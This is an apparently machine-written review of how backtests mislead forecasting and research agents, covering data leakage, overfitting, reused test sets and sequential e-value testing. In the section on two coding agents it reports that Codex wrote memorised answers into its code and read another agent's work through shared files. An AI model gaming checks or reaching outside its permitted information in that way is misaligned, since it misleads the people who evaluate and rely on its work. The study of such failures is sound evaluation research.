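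Stated cutoffs are not fully reliable either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a version of GPT-4o that normally responded that it had no knowledge of events after October 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible November meeting. The paper recommends leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date instead.

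### Searches that return later pages

Many forecasting systems search the web, and researchers who backtest them usually rely on the search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* checked these filters on about 390 resolved questions. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages had changed since publication, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Others were old articles with links to recent news beside them. One timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

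The same study measured the effect on 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. A language model's Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that contained strong or direct evidence of the outcome. The average effect over all questions would be smaller, because the study chose these 93 for their leaks.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what search services returned while prediction-market questions were still open. After 60 of the questions had settled, they repeated the searches with date filters and had one language model make forecasts from each set of results.

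| Search results | Questions whose outcome the results all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, filtered by date afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, filtered by date afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered by date afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |

Most of the 10% for the recorded results comes from outcomes that were already public and from labelling mistakes by the language model. Market prices scored 0.176 on the full set of questions, so date-filtered search made an ordinary forecaster look much better than the market. Exa's filter removed every page it dated after the cutoff, but 61% of its results had no date and passed through.

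Even an unchanged page can leak information through its place in the search rankings. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. Discarding pages that contain later information does not prevent this leak, and it can make a question too easy if the original version of a discarded page would have misled the forecaster.

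Recording searches in advance, as Tao and colleagues do, preserves both the pages and the record of which pages the search returned. But it works only for questions that someone was recording at the time. It also does not remove what a model remembers, so Tao and colleagues ranked only models released before the questions opened.

### Questions chosen with hindsight

The choice of questions can leak answers to a candidate that has no memory and no search engine. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster that knows the test is in 2025 and contains only resolved questions can rule out yes, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that followed from the date of the test. At a rate of 10%, a candidate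 could deduce 20 of the 200 answers. If it flipped a coin for the rest, its expected score would be 55%, the same as for the best of ten candidates that flipped a coin for every question.

Researchers also write questions from later news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. On one such dataset, even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Some questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether police would find a body in a bin on a particular block in Detroit.

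*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test. This rule prevents the deduction about the Queen, but later events can still affect which topics the questions cover. After a company closes, for example, newspapers write less about it, so researchers are less likely to write questions about its later revenue.

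### Telling the model to ignore what came later

The easiest remedy is to tell a model to ignore what it knows about later events. Li and colleagues told their nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, which closed 48% of the gap between questions the models could have seen and questions they could not. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because elections and wars receive more coverage.

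Asking the models to write out their reasoning changed little. The three models trained specifically to reason had a larger remaining gap than the other six (0.097 versus 0.067), even though about 99% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check for leakage.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked about US economic growth. When the instruction appeared only in the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions, the model was right about whether growth exceeded 2.5% in 98% of the later quarters it answered. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time. When the instruction also appeared in the question, the model refused to answer for 38 of 51 quarters, and refusals cannot be scored as forecasts.

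### Hiding names and dates

Masking removes names and dates to keep a model from recalling the outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked companies, people, places, numbers and dates in the opening statements of earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in 31% of calls by small companies.

Single headlines were safer. The model correctly named the company for 7.5% of masked headlines about the largest firms. Random guessing would have been right 1.4% of the time, and always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time, so the result is little evidence of memory.

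Recognising a company also differs from recalling what its shares did next. When the researchers reduced each headline to an anonymous sentence about its economic effect, GPT-4o recognised Apple in 46% of cases from before its training cutoff and 39% of cases from after it, whose outcomes could not have been in its training data. Recognition shows that the model could have drawn on a memory of the outcome, but not how much that memory improved the forecast. Removing more detail would prevent recognition, but it would also remove the information the forecast needs.

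*From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for trading agents, hides share names, dates, both or neither, which helps researchers tell whether a model relies on the names or the dates. It computes returns and volatility from the original prices, so these numbers keep their predictive value, but a model could also use them to work out the hidden names or dates. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) found this problem in chemistry. Hiding the name of a property lowered a measure of recall only from 87% to 83%, compared with the roughly 10% expected from coincidence alone. The models evidently recognised the property from the example values in the prompt.

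### Languages that cannot express look-ahead

A designer can prevent leaks like the planted strategy's by restricting the form a candidate can take. In Gencay's system, the language model builds strategies from a fixed set of tools, none of which can read a future return. The search still worked under this restriction, with 99 of 100 proposals valid. When the model wrote its proposals freely, without checks along the way, all 60 were invalid.

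*AQuA* (Guo, Huang et al., 2026) uses a language of trading formulas in which each operator uses only current or earlier values. If the expressions $f$ and $g$ depend, at time $t$, only on data up to $t$, then an operator applied to their values at $t$ or earlier gives a result that also depends only on data up to $t$. Raw prices and volumes meet this condition, so every formula built from them does too, however long it is.

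The guarantee covers the data a formula uses, but not why the language model proposed that formula. A language model trained on text about a period may choose a formula that suits that period, as economists who lived through the crisis might. The formula's length limits how much hindsight it can contain. For a 50-bit formula and 200 independent questions, the description-length margin is 31 points. That margin is wide, but hindsight has no such limit when a language model answers each question itself.

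The data can also contain hindsight that no operator put there. Gencay drew the 453 companies from a current list, so most companies that had failed were missing. Companies also revise their accounts. In 2002, Enron changed its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer show the original figures.

### Models trained only on text before a date

The most direct remedy for memory is to train a model only on text from before the tested events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite several research groups that build such models, but they did not test one themselves. Withholding later text does seem to remove most of the memory, though the best evidence that they and Li and colleagues offer is indirect, because it comes from ordinary models tested on events after their training cutoffs. Recall of economic figures collapses for those events, and forecasts get worse at each model's own cutoff.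 GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff.

*Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for using these models in economics, sets out when a guarantee about training data is enough to justify conclusions from a test. For a date-limited model, the guarantee depends on the dates of its training texts. If designers collect old web pages today and sort them by publication date, the pages may contain text added after that date, the same problem that defeats search filters.

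A backtest that covers twenty years needs a series of models with successive cutoffs, and the earliest have the least text to learn from. If the agent will act on a current model trained on far more text, the scores of these older models are only indirect evidence of its accuracy. Even with the cutoffs, people who know what happened still choose the design and the prompts.

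## How selected models have performed on new data

Finance and machine learning both have long records of how models performed after they were selected. Many trading strategies lost most of their measured advantage on new data. In machine learning, models chosen on heavily reused test sets usually stayed ahead of the models they had beaten, even when their accuracy fell.

### Trading strategies after the backtest

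Quantopian was a website where anyone could write a trading algorithm and backtest it on past prices. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with at least six months of later performance. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later results. The more backtests a user had run, the larger the gap between backtest and later performance tended to be.

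The low 2.5% figure is weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems, because six months is too short to measure skill well. A Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, they would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. The link with the number of backtests is better evidence, since noise in the later results would not produce it.

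Commercial products did no better. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) examined 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted, and found that the median fall in the Sharpe ratio from backtest to live trading was 73%. LeCompte's summary, *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives a median ratio of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live results between 2005 and 2015. According to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), the average backtest covered 10.7 years, and the researchers selected the strategies with enough data from a database of about 3,000. Products that banks withdrew soon after launch may be missing from the sample, in which case the typical fall was even larger.

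Luck alone could explain this fall only if the banks had searched heavily. A Sharpe ratio measured over 10.7 years has a standard error of about 0.3, so the median fell by roughly 2.9 standard errors. To gain that much from selection, a typical product would have to be the best of about 300 independent, equally good versions. A bank can easily test that many, but the live period also included a financial crisis, and other investors may have copied the strategies. The comparison cannot separate the effects of selection, the crisis and copying.

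### Predictors that researchers published

Academic research offers a way to separate them, because studies are usually published several years after their data end. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff followed 97 variables that earlier studies had found to predict share returns. For each variable, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest.

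| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 323 months | 0.58% | |
| After the data ended, before publication | 56 months | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.26% | 58% |

The estimated declines come from a regression that compares each predictor's later returns with its earlier ones, so they differ slightly from the declines in the simple averages.

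Returns that came from luck in the original data should disappear as soon as new data begins. The 26% decline before publication is an upper limit on the effect of selection, because some of it may come from investors who read drafts and traded on them. Selection should not explain the further decline after publication, which McLean and Pontiff attribute to investors who learned of the predictors and traded on them. Trading in the affected shares rose after publication, and returns fell less for predictors that depended on shares that were costly or risky to trade.

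Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, found almost the same initial decline in 207 predictors, which kept 74% of their returns in the first three years after the original data ended. Estimates from such short periods are imprecise. Chen and Zimmermann put the standard error of McLean and Pontiff's figure at about 10 percentage points, so selection could account for anywhere from none to 46% of published returns.

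They narrow this range by looking at how strong the original evidence was. Of the 207 predictors, 74 have a t-ratio above 4, which a worthless predictor reaches about once in 16,000 tries. Three separate studies applied shrinkage to the whole distribution of t-ratios and attributed only 10% to 15% of the published returns to selection.

This seems to contradict Harvey and colleagues, who argued that most claimed findings in the field are probably false. But Chen and Zimmermann point out that Harvey and colleagues' own estimates imply that fewer than 10% of the findings are false. Much of the disagreement is about what failing a strict test means. A predictor with a t-ratio of 2.5 misses the hurdle of 3.0 but may still be much more likely to be real than not.

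Definitions also explain much of the dispute over replication. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) reported that only 35% of the factors they tested had statistically significant returns. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, reached 82.4% in three steps:

- A longer sample, 15 more factors and a different way of building portfolios raised the rate to 55.6%.
- Leaving out factors that the original studies had never found significant raised it to 61.3%.
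- Measuring the return beyond what exposure to the overall market would explain raised it to 82.4%.

A standard correction for multiple tests lowers the rate to 75.6%. Jensen and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model, in which they start by assuming that every factor earns nothing extra and then use evidence from similar factors to improve the estimate for each one. That model returns the rate to 82.4%, and it stays there when they include data from 93 countries. Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar methods, but the researchers have published their data and code.

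The same set of predictors can have a high replication rate and a large decline in returns. A factor replicates if its average return is reliably above zero, even if it earns half of what the original paper reported. Jensen and colleagues expect some decline even for real factors, because shrinkage pulls every estimate towards zero. The observed decline is somewhat larger than their model predicts, which they say could be due to either trading by other investors or data mining.

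Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, had a computer search 29,000 accounting ratios and keep those with a t-ratio above 2. The selected ratios and the published predictors both kept about half of their returns after the original periods, so expert judgement does not seem to explain why the published predictors kept working. A large mechanical search can therefore find real patterns, but an investor who expected the full backtested return would have earned only about half of it.

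Chen and Zimmermann found that attempts to predict the return of the whole market in real time replicate poorly. They warn that their favourable results on individual shares may not be typical, because researchers who study individual shares use standard data and simple methods.

### Test sets that researchers reused for years

Machine-learning researchers have tuned models on a few public test sets far more often than textbooks recommend. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that were for years the standard tests of image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each by following the original procedures. Accuracy on the new images fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

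Improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones, as Bertran and colleagues note in reviewing this evidence. If overfitting had caused the falls in accuracy, the models that scored highest on the old images should have lost their lead. Small differences in how the researchers collected the images are a more likely cause. The old scores ranked the models well but overstated how accurate they would be on similar photographs.

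Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the rankings that entrants could see during more than a hundred Kaggle competitions with the final rankings on separate data. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though entrants could submit repeatedly and adjust their models in response to their scores. The public scores were therefore usually a good guide to performance on the separate data.

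### Tuning and research agents

The searches in these older records were mostly run by people, who submit far fewer candidates than a program can. Automated tuning gives evidence on faster searches. It adjusts hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that designers fix before training a model. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed runs from seven published collections. They measured how often a search passed over a better model that it had already found:

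$$\text{relative overtuning} = \frac{E(c_T)-\min_t E(c_t)}{E(c_1)-\min_t E(c_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the configuration with the best validation score after $t$ trials, and $E$ is its error on new data. Suppose a search starts with a model whose error is 45%, later holds one with an error of 40%, and finally selects one with an error of 42%. It has lost two of the five points it had gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.4. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the starting one.

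Schneider and colleagues set aside the roughly 38% of runs in which tuning had improved performance on new data by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because such small improvements make the ratio unstable. Of the remaining runs, about 60% showed no overtuning, and about 10% ended with a model worse than the first one tried. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half their runs. Overtuning was less common with more data and more common with longer tuning.

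Research agents search over whole programs instead of a few settings. Toledo and colleagues (2025) tested an agent called AIRA-dojo on MLE-bench, a benchmark that uses past Kaggle competitions. When they chose its final submissions by test score instead of validation score, the share that earned medals rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. This increase overstates how much selection by validation score lowered the medal rate, because choosing the highest test score also selects for luck on the test set.

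Earlier systems also got worse when they ran longer, and researchers blamed overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this explanation with AIRA2 on 30 competitions. In one version, agents split the data and reported their own scores, as in the earlier systems. In the other, the designers fixed the splits, hid the answers, and scored every candidate outside the agents' control. The table gives the average percentile on the competition leaderboards. Higher is better, and the standard errors are about 4 points.

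| Scoring method | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed external scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Test performance kept improving with external scoring, even when Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose the winner on the same data that had guided the search. Choosing it on unseen data instead made little difference. The researchers conclude that inconsistent evaluation, rather than overfitting, caused most of the earlier decline, though they expect overfitting could still become a problem with more computing power.

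Scoring candidates on different questions can make comparisons much less reliable when the candidates are similar. Suppose two candidates give the same answer to 95% of yes-or-no questions. If both answer the same 200 questions, they will differ on only about ten, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 5 points if each answers a separate set of 200. Among 1,000 candidates that guess at random but agree with each other this often, the best should score under 54% on shared questions, but 61% on separate ones.

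Other evidence suggests that fixed splits were not the only reason for the improvement. Schneider and colleagues review studies in which drawing new splits for each configuration improved the final model, especially when each configuration was scored on a single holdout. The change in AIRA2 also took scoring away from the agents, whose evaluation code sometimes contained bugs, including one that gave perfect validation scores on any split. The experiment did not test fixed splits and external scoring separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the gain.

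### Two coding agents on the same task

An agent can also use information that the designers did not mean to give it. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write a program that identifies verses of the Quran in speech transcripts. Each agent made three attempts, keeping a change only if it lowered the score, which adds three kinds of error. A program that does nothing scores 2.0.

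The first experiment scored the agents on all 258 recordings, with no holdout, and the error reports showed the correct verses. Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. But the final Codex programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, many of them answers to particular recordings, while the Claude Code programs contained none. Codex had been only modestly ahead after 13 trials, when Claude Code had stopped.

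For the second experiment, Askarbekuly and colleagues held out 107 recordings, told both agents about the holdout, removed the answers from the error reports, and isolated each run. They isolated the runs because agents were finding other ways to get information. One Codex run had read a Claude Code run's unfinished solution through shared version-control files. After these changes, neither agent wrote answers into its code.

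| Run | Score during the search | Score on held-out recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 |

The very high held-out score for Codex 2 comes mostly from one mistake. The holdout had only two recordings that were not recitations, and Codex 2 failed to reject one of them, which added 0.5 to its score. Without that part of the score, Codex averaged 0.085 and Claude Code 0.121, so the extra optimisation did not make the Codex programs worse on new recordings.

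Codex 1 had the lowest score during the search, by a small margin. Choosing it would have done little harm, since its held-out score was close to the best of the six. But its error on new recordings was more than eleven times its error during the search. The experiment had only three runs per agent on one task, so it is weak evidence about the agents in general. It also changed four conditions at once, so it cannot show which of them stopped the memorisation.

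### How little information a good strategy needs

Bertran and colleagues had agents rebuild models from short prompts, and the results also show how much a search's success depends on detailed information about its validation set. The original searches tried up to several hundred programs per task and set 41 records for validation score. When agents rebuilt the 41 record-setting models from 32-token prompts, 38 came within 5% of the original score or beat it. The three failures were in image recognition, and 64-token prompts did not reduce their number.

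In a separate test on language-model training, a 16-token summary was enough, but at 8 tokens the summary lost details such as the batch size and performance collapsed. Agents with a blank prompt did only about as well as the first program in each search, so the short prompts had given the rebuilding agents information they would not have supplied themselves.

In another set of runs, Bertran and colleagues told the searching agent only whether each new model beat the best one so far, which is even less than the original Ladder reveals. On all eight tasks, the final models matched or slightly outperformed those from searches with full numerical scores on held-out data, so the exact scores had apparently added little useful information.

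One-bit feedback also limits how many different models the search could have produced. Each run allowed 50 submissions and stopped after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so by the seventh there are

$$\binom{49}{6} \approx 14\text{ million}$$

possible histories. A union bound over these gives a margin of 4.7 percentage points on 5,000 validation examples. A sharper bound for accuracies far from 50% cuts the largest margin in the experiments to about 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9. On 200 questions, the simpler bound would give a margin of more than 23 points.

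To provoke overfitting, Bertran and colleagues let agents see the validation answers. For some tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels, which makes memorisation more rewarding. The agents soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score.

Even with 128-token prompts, the rebuilt models' scores tracked the held-out results rather than the inflated validation scores. A rebuilt model failed the test if its score did not come within 5% of the validation score. All 38 overfitted models failed, as did 6 of the other 64.

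The thresholds are loose, however, so a rebuilt version of a model with 94% accuracy could lose 4.7 percentage points and still count as a match. The test can therefore miss the smaller inflation that comes from picking the luckiest of many legitimate candidates. The close agreement between validation and held-out scores in the ordinary runs is better evidence that this inflation was small. Bertran and colleagues note that the direct-access experiment does not represent every subtle form of overuse.

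### Why the records differ

Test size explains a large part of the contrast. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a measured accuracy of 94% has a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points. The best of 1,000 equally good, independent models would gain about 0.8 points from luck. The best of 1,000 worthless trading strategies, tested on ten years of data, should show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.0. That is higher than the ratio from simply holding US shares in either of the periods Gencay studied.

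The lengths of the financial records fit this explanation too. The published predictors had an average of 27 years of data and the banks' strategies had 10.7, so the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.19 for the predictors and 0.31 for the strategies. The number of possible answers may also matter. Bertran and colleagues cite work by Feldman and colleagues (2019) showing that reusing a test does less harm when each question has many possible answers, as in ImageNet with its 1,000 categories, and the most harm when the questions are yes-or-no.

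If the candidates are fixed in advance, a large test set becomes less protective only slowly as the search tries more models. In the CIFAR-10 example, going from 1,000 models to a million would raise the gain due to luck from 0.8 points to 1.2. A search that learns from its scores can inflate them more. Schneider and colleagues describe a 2025 study of 64 datasets in which larger validation sets reduced the inflation from picking a winner, but inflation from the search adapting to the scores could persist.

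The size of real differences between candidates matters as much as the noise. Chen and Zimmermann report on a search through 18,113 accounting-based strategies in which 30% had absolute t-ratios above 2, against about 5% expected from luck. If the t-ratios follow a normal distribution centred on zero, this spread implies that noise makes up about 27% of a typical winner's measured advantage. The share was 76% in the earlier example of 1,000 candidates on 200 questions, where true accuracies varied by 2 points. Large real differences help explain why a mechanical search of accounting data found strategies that lasted. They also fit the success of one-bit feedback, which can guide a search only if many improvements are large enough to detect reliably.

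This protection is likely to weaken most as search becomes stronger. Once a search has found the large improvements, the remaining candidates differ less, but the test is as noisy as before. On 10,000 yes-or-no questions, if the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 94% of the winner's lead over the average is real. At 0.5 points, half the lead is real, and at 0.2 points only 14% is. So if an agent keeps searching among nearly equal models, its best score will rise while the models hardly improve.

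Luck also inflates the best score less when candidates are similar. Mania and colleagues (2019), whose work Bertran and colleagues review, found that models from ordinary machine-learning research often make very similar predictions, and proved that this similarity lets the same test set support more comparisons. For the same reason, 1,000 near-duplicates count as only a few effective trials.

Similarity among candidates explains less about why selected predictors held up in finance. McLean and Pontiff found an average correlation of only 0.033 between the returns of different predictors, yet many of them held up. This is compatible with Jensen and colleagues' grouping of 153 factors into 13 themes whose members are highly correlated. If the themes were equal in size, with a correlation of 0.5 within each and none between them, the average over all pairs would be about 0.035. Thirteen themes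 would still have far more independent variation than a set of near-copies. Similarity among candidates also doesn't guarantee that the selected one will perform well. Gençay's language-model searches produced many near-copies, but none of the selected strategies had a held-out Sharpe ratio clearly above zero.

Whether this protection holds under stronger search depends on how the search works. A system that makes small changes to one program may keep producing similar models. AIRA2 keeps a varied population and combines different programs, which helps it find better solutions but also makes it more likely that a program scores well by luck.

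A short description also protects less against overfitting when the data are noisier, so a trading rule can be as short as a machine-learning recipe and still be far more misleading. Specifying one of 29,000 accounting ratios takes about 15 bits. Choosing the best of that many worthless strategies could inflate the Sharpe ratio by up to 1.4 on ten years of returns. Choosing among the same number of models could inflate accuracy by at most about 3 points on 5,000 validation images.

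In finance, more complex strategies seem to lose more of their performance on new data. Suhonen and colleagues found that the Sharpe ratios of the most complex strategies fell by over 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a study of published share-price anomalies, likewise found that the number of operations needed to calculate a signal helped predict how much its performance would fall. Complex strategies may also cost more to trade, so overfitting may not explain the whole difference.

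Short descriptions leave little room for memorised answers, which take up space that a general method does not need. A stronger search could lose this protection abruptly. The Quran has 6,236 verses, so naming one takes about 13 bits, and the 41 verse numbers in one Codex program could hold over 500 bits. That program is still short for software. An agent that can write long programs and see individual answers can easily store them unless the designers block its access or penalise the extra length.

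Changing markets account for much of what remains. A profitable pattern in share prices can shrink when investors trade on it, whereas photographs do not change when researchers learn to classify them. The clearest evidence is the additional fall in returns after publication, which McLean and Pontiff put at 32% or more of the original return. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* also found that the loss in Sharpe ratio was about 5 percentage points larger for each year later that a strategy was published, though more intensive data mining could have produced the same trend.

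Stronger search would not remove this difference between the fields and might well increase it. If many traders use similar agents on the same prices, they will probably find the same real patterns and compete away the profits sooner. A larger backtest could then measure the past advantage more precisely without making it last longer.

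## Testing only on events that happen after the model is fixed

A larger backtest still measures performance only on past events. The designers can instead fix a candidate, wait, and score it on events that happen afterward. If the best of 1,000 coin-flippers scored 61% on the 200 old questions, it should score about 50% on 200 new ones.

The winner was chosen before anyone knew the answers to the new questions, so luck on them, unlike luck on the old questions, couldn't affect the choice and averages zero. This holds however many candidates the search tried and however it used their scores, so nobody needs to count the trials. Leakage disappears too, because no training text, web page or database can contain an answer that doesn't exist yet.

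The forecast must also come before the outcome. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of carbon-intensity forecasts for Nordic electricity, includes two relevant tests. In one, the researchers forecast hours that fell after the models' public release, but they ran the forecasts once the outcomes were known. In the other, a scheduled job issues each four-day forecast within hours of the start of the period it covers. The first test keeps the outcomes out of the models' training data, but only the second rules out adjusting a model after seeing how it did.

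### How luck returns

Suppose the designers fix 1,000 coin-flippers, score them all on 200 fresh questions and keep the best. Its expected score is 61% again, because using the fresh questions to pick a winner turns them into a backtest. To get an unbiased score, the designers need to test the winner alone on another set of questions. Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that once a designer uses a test result to modify a candidate, that sample is also no longer fresh for the modified version.

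Even a single candidate can pass by luck if the designers keep checking its score and stop when it looks good. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates this with 200 flips of a fair coin. An ordinary 5% test for bias, repeated after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 flips, gave a false positive in 16.5% of runs. Designers who wait for new outcomes have good reason to check early, since every extra month of testing delays the use of a good model, so they need a test that remains valid whenever they stop.

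### Betting against the claim of no skill

One such test treats evidence as winnings. The designers start with one unit of imaginary money and bet on the candidate, at even odds, before each answer arrives. If they stake a fraction $\lambda$ of their current wealth each time, a right answer multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda$ and a wrong one by $1-\lambda$. After $k$ right answers out of $n$, the wealth is

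$$E_n = (1+\lambda)^k(1-\lambda)^{n-k}$$

Statisticians call this number an e-value. If the candidate has no edge, its chance of being right is never above 50%, whatever has happened so far. The bets are then fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. A large e-value is therefore evidence of an edge.

Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often luck can produce a large one. If the candidate has no edge,

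$$\Pr\left(E_n \ge \frac1\alpha \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha$$

Suppose a candidate has no edge, and the designers start with a wealth of 1 and stop betting as soon as it reaches 20. No choice of when to stop can raise their expected wealth above 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives a simple case, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is at most one half. The designers can therefore check after every question and accept a candidate as soon as their wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever accepting one that has no edge.

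Suppose the designers stake 20% each time and the candidate gets 120 of 200 fresh questions right. The wealth is $1.2^{120}\times 0.8^{80}$, or about 56, so the candidate passes. To have a wealth of at least 20 at question 200, it needs 118 right answers, compared with 113 for an ordinary test that the designers run only once. In return for the stricter standard, a very good candidate can pass much sooner, for example by getting the first 17 questions right.

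The size of the bets affects how quickly evidence builds up, but not whether the test is valid. If the candidate's true accuracy is $p$, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$g = p\ln(1+\lambda) + (1-p)\ln(1-\lambda)$$

per question. This is largest when $\lambda = 2p-1$, so 20% is the best stake for a candidate with 60% accuracy. For one with 53% accuracy the best stake is 6%, and stakes of 20% would gradually lose the money even though the candidate has real skill. Designers who don't know $p$ can divide the initial unit among several stakes and add up the results.

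The threshold of 20 is somewhat stricter than necessary for a test of limited length. In the coin simulation, a betting test gave a false alarm in 3.1% of runs, below the permitted 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how designers who commit to a final date can use a lower threshold, though they may lose the guarantee if they continue past that date.

The outcome of each forecast must be known before the next bet. If a candidate makes a one-year forecast every month, eleven earlier forecasts are still unresolved each time, and *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that multiplying the results together is then invalid. The designers can split the forecasts into twelve series so that forecasts within each series don't overlap, but keeping the combined test valid can greatly reduce its power.

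### Sharing one error budget

When there are many candidates, each one with no edge has its own chance of reaching 20 by luck. The designers can limit the overall chance of a false pass by dividing a single error budget $\alpha$ among the candidates. When they register candidate $h$, they give it a share $\pi_h$, with the shares summing to at most 1, and accept it only if its wealth reaches $1/(\alpha\pi_h)$. By Ville's inequality, a candidate with no edge passes with probability at most $\alpha\pi_h$. These probabilities add up to at most $\alpha$, so the chance that any candidate with no edge passes is at most $\alpha$ for the whole search, even if the candidates are near-copies of one another.

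The table shows the disadvantage of a smaller share when $\alpha = 5\%$. The figures for right answers are based on stakes of 20%, and the figures for waits are based on the best stake for each accuracy.

| Share of the budget | Wealth needed | Right answers needed at question 200 | Average wait at 60% accuracy | Average wait at 53% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 20 | 118 | 150 questions | 1,700 questions |
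| One tenth | 200 | 124 | 260 questions | 2,900 questions |
| One thousandth | 20,000 | 135 | 490 questions | 5,500 questions |

The candidate with 120 right answers and a wealth of 56 would pass if it were the only one, but not if it shared the budget equally with nine others. The wait grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so testing 1,000 takes about 3.3 times as long as testing one. The designers can shorten the wait by using the backtest as a filter and registering only the candidates that did best. An inflated backtest score does no harm, because it affects which candidates enter the test but not their scores on new events.

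If the designers only need to know which candidate is best, they can avoid splitting the budget. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026) keeps a separate account for each possible answer, bets against that answer, and eliminates it when the account reaches $1/\alpha$. The method errs only if it eliminates the correct answer, so having more wrong answers does not increase the risk of error. It identifies the best candidate but does not show that this candidate is good enough to use.

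### PROMOTE

Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, turn these ideas into PROMOTE, a protocol for software agents that keep inventing trading rules:

1. Before scoring a new rule, the system freezes its code, settings and cost assumptions, stores a cryptographic fingerprint of them, and assigns the rule a share of the lifetime budget.
2. It updates the rule's wealth using only later returns, after trading costs. It spreads the initial unit over five stakes between 2.5% and 35%.
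3. It promotes the rule when its wealth reaches the threshold. Trading can start in the next session at the earliest, so the return that triggered the promotion does not count as profit.

An agent may use everything it has seen to design its next rule, because none of that evidence counts towards the new rule's wealth. The system does not return an abandoned rule's share, and any edited version needs its own share. Otherwise an agent could keep restarting the same idea until one version got lucky.

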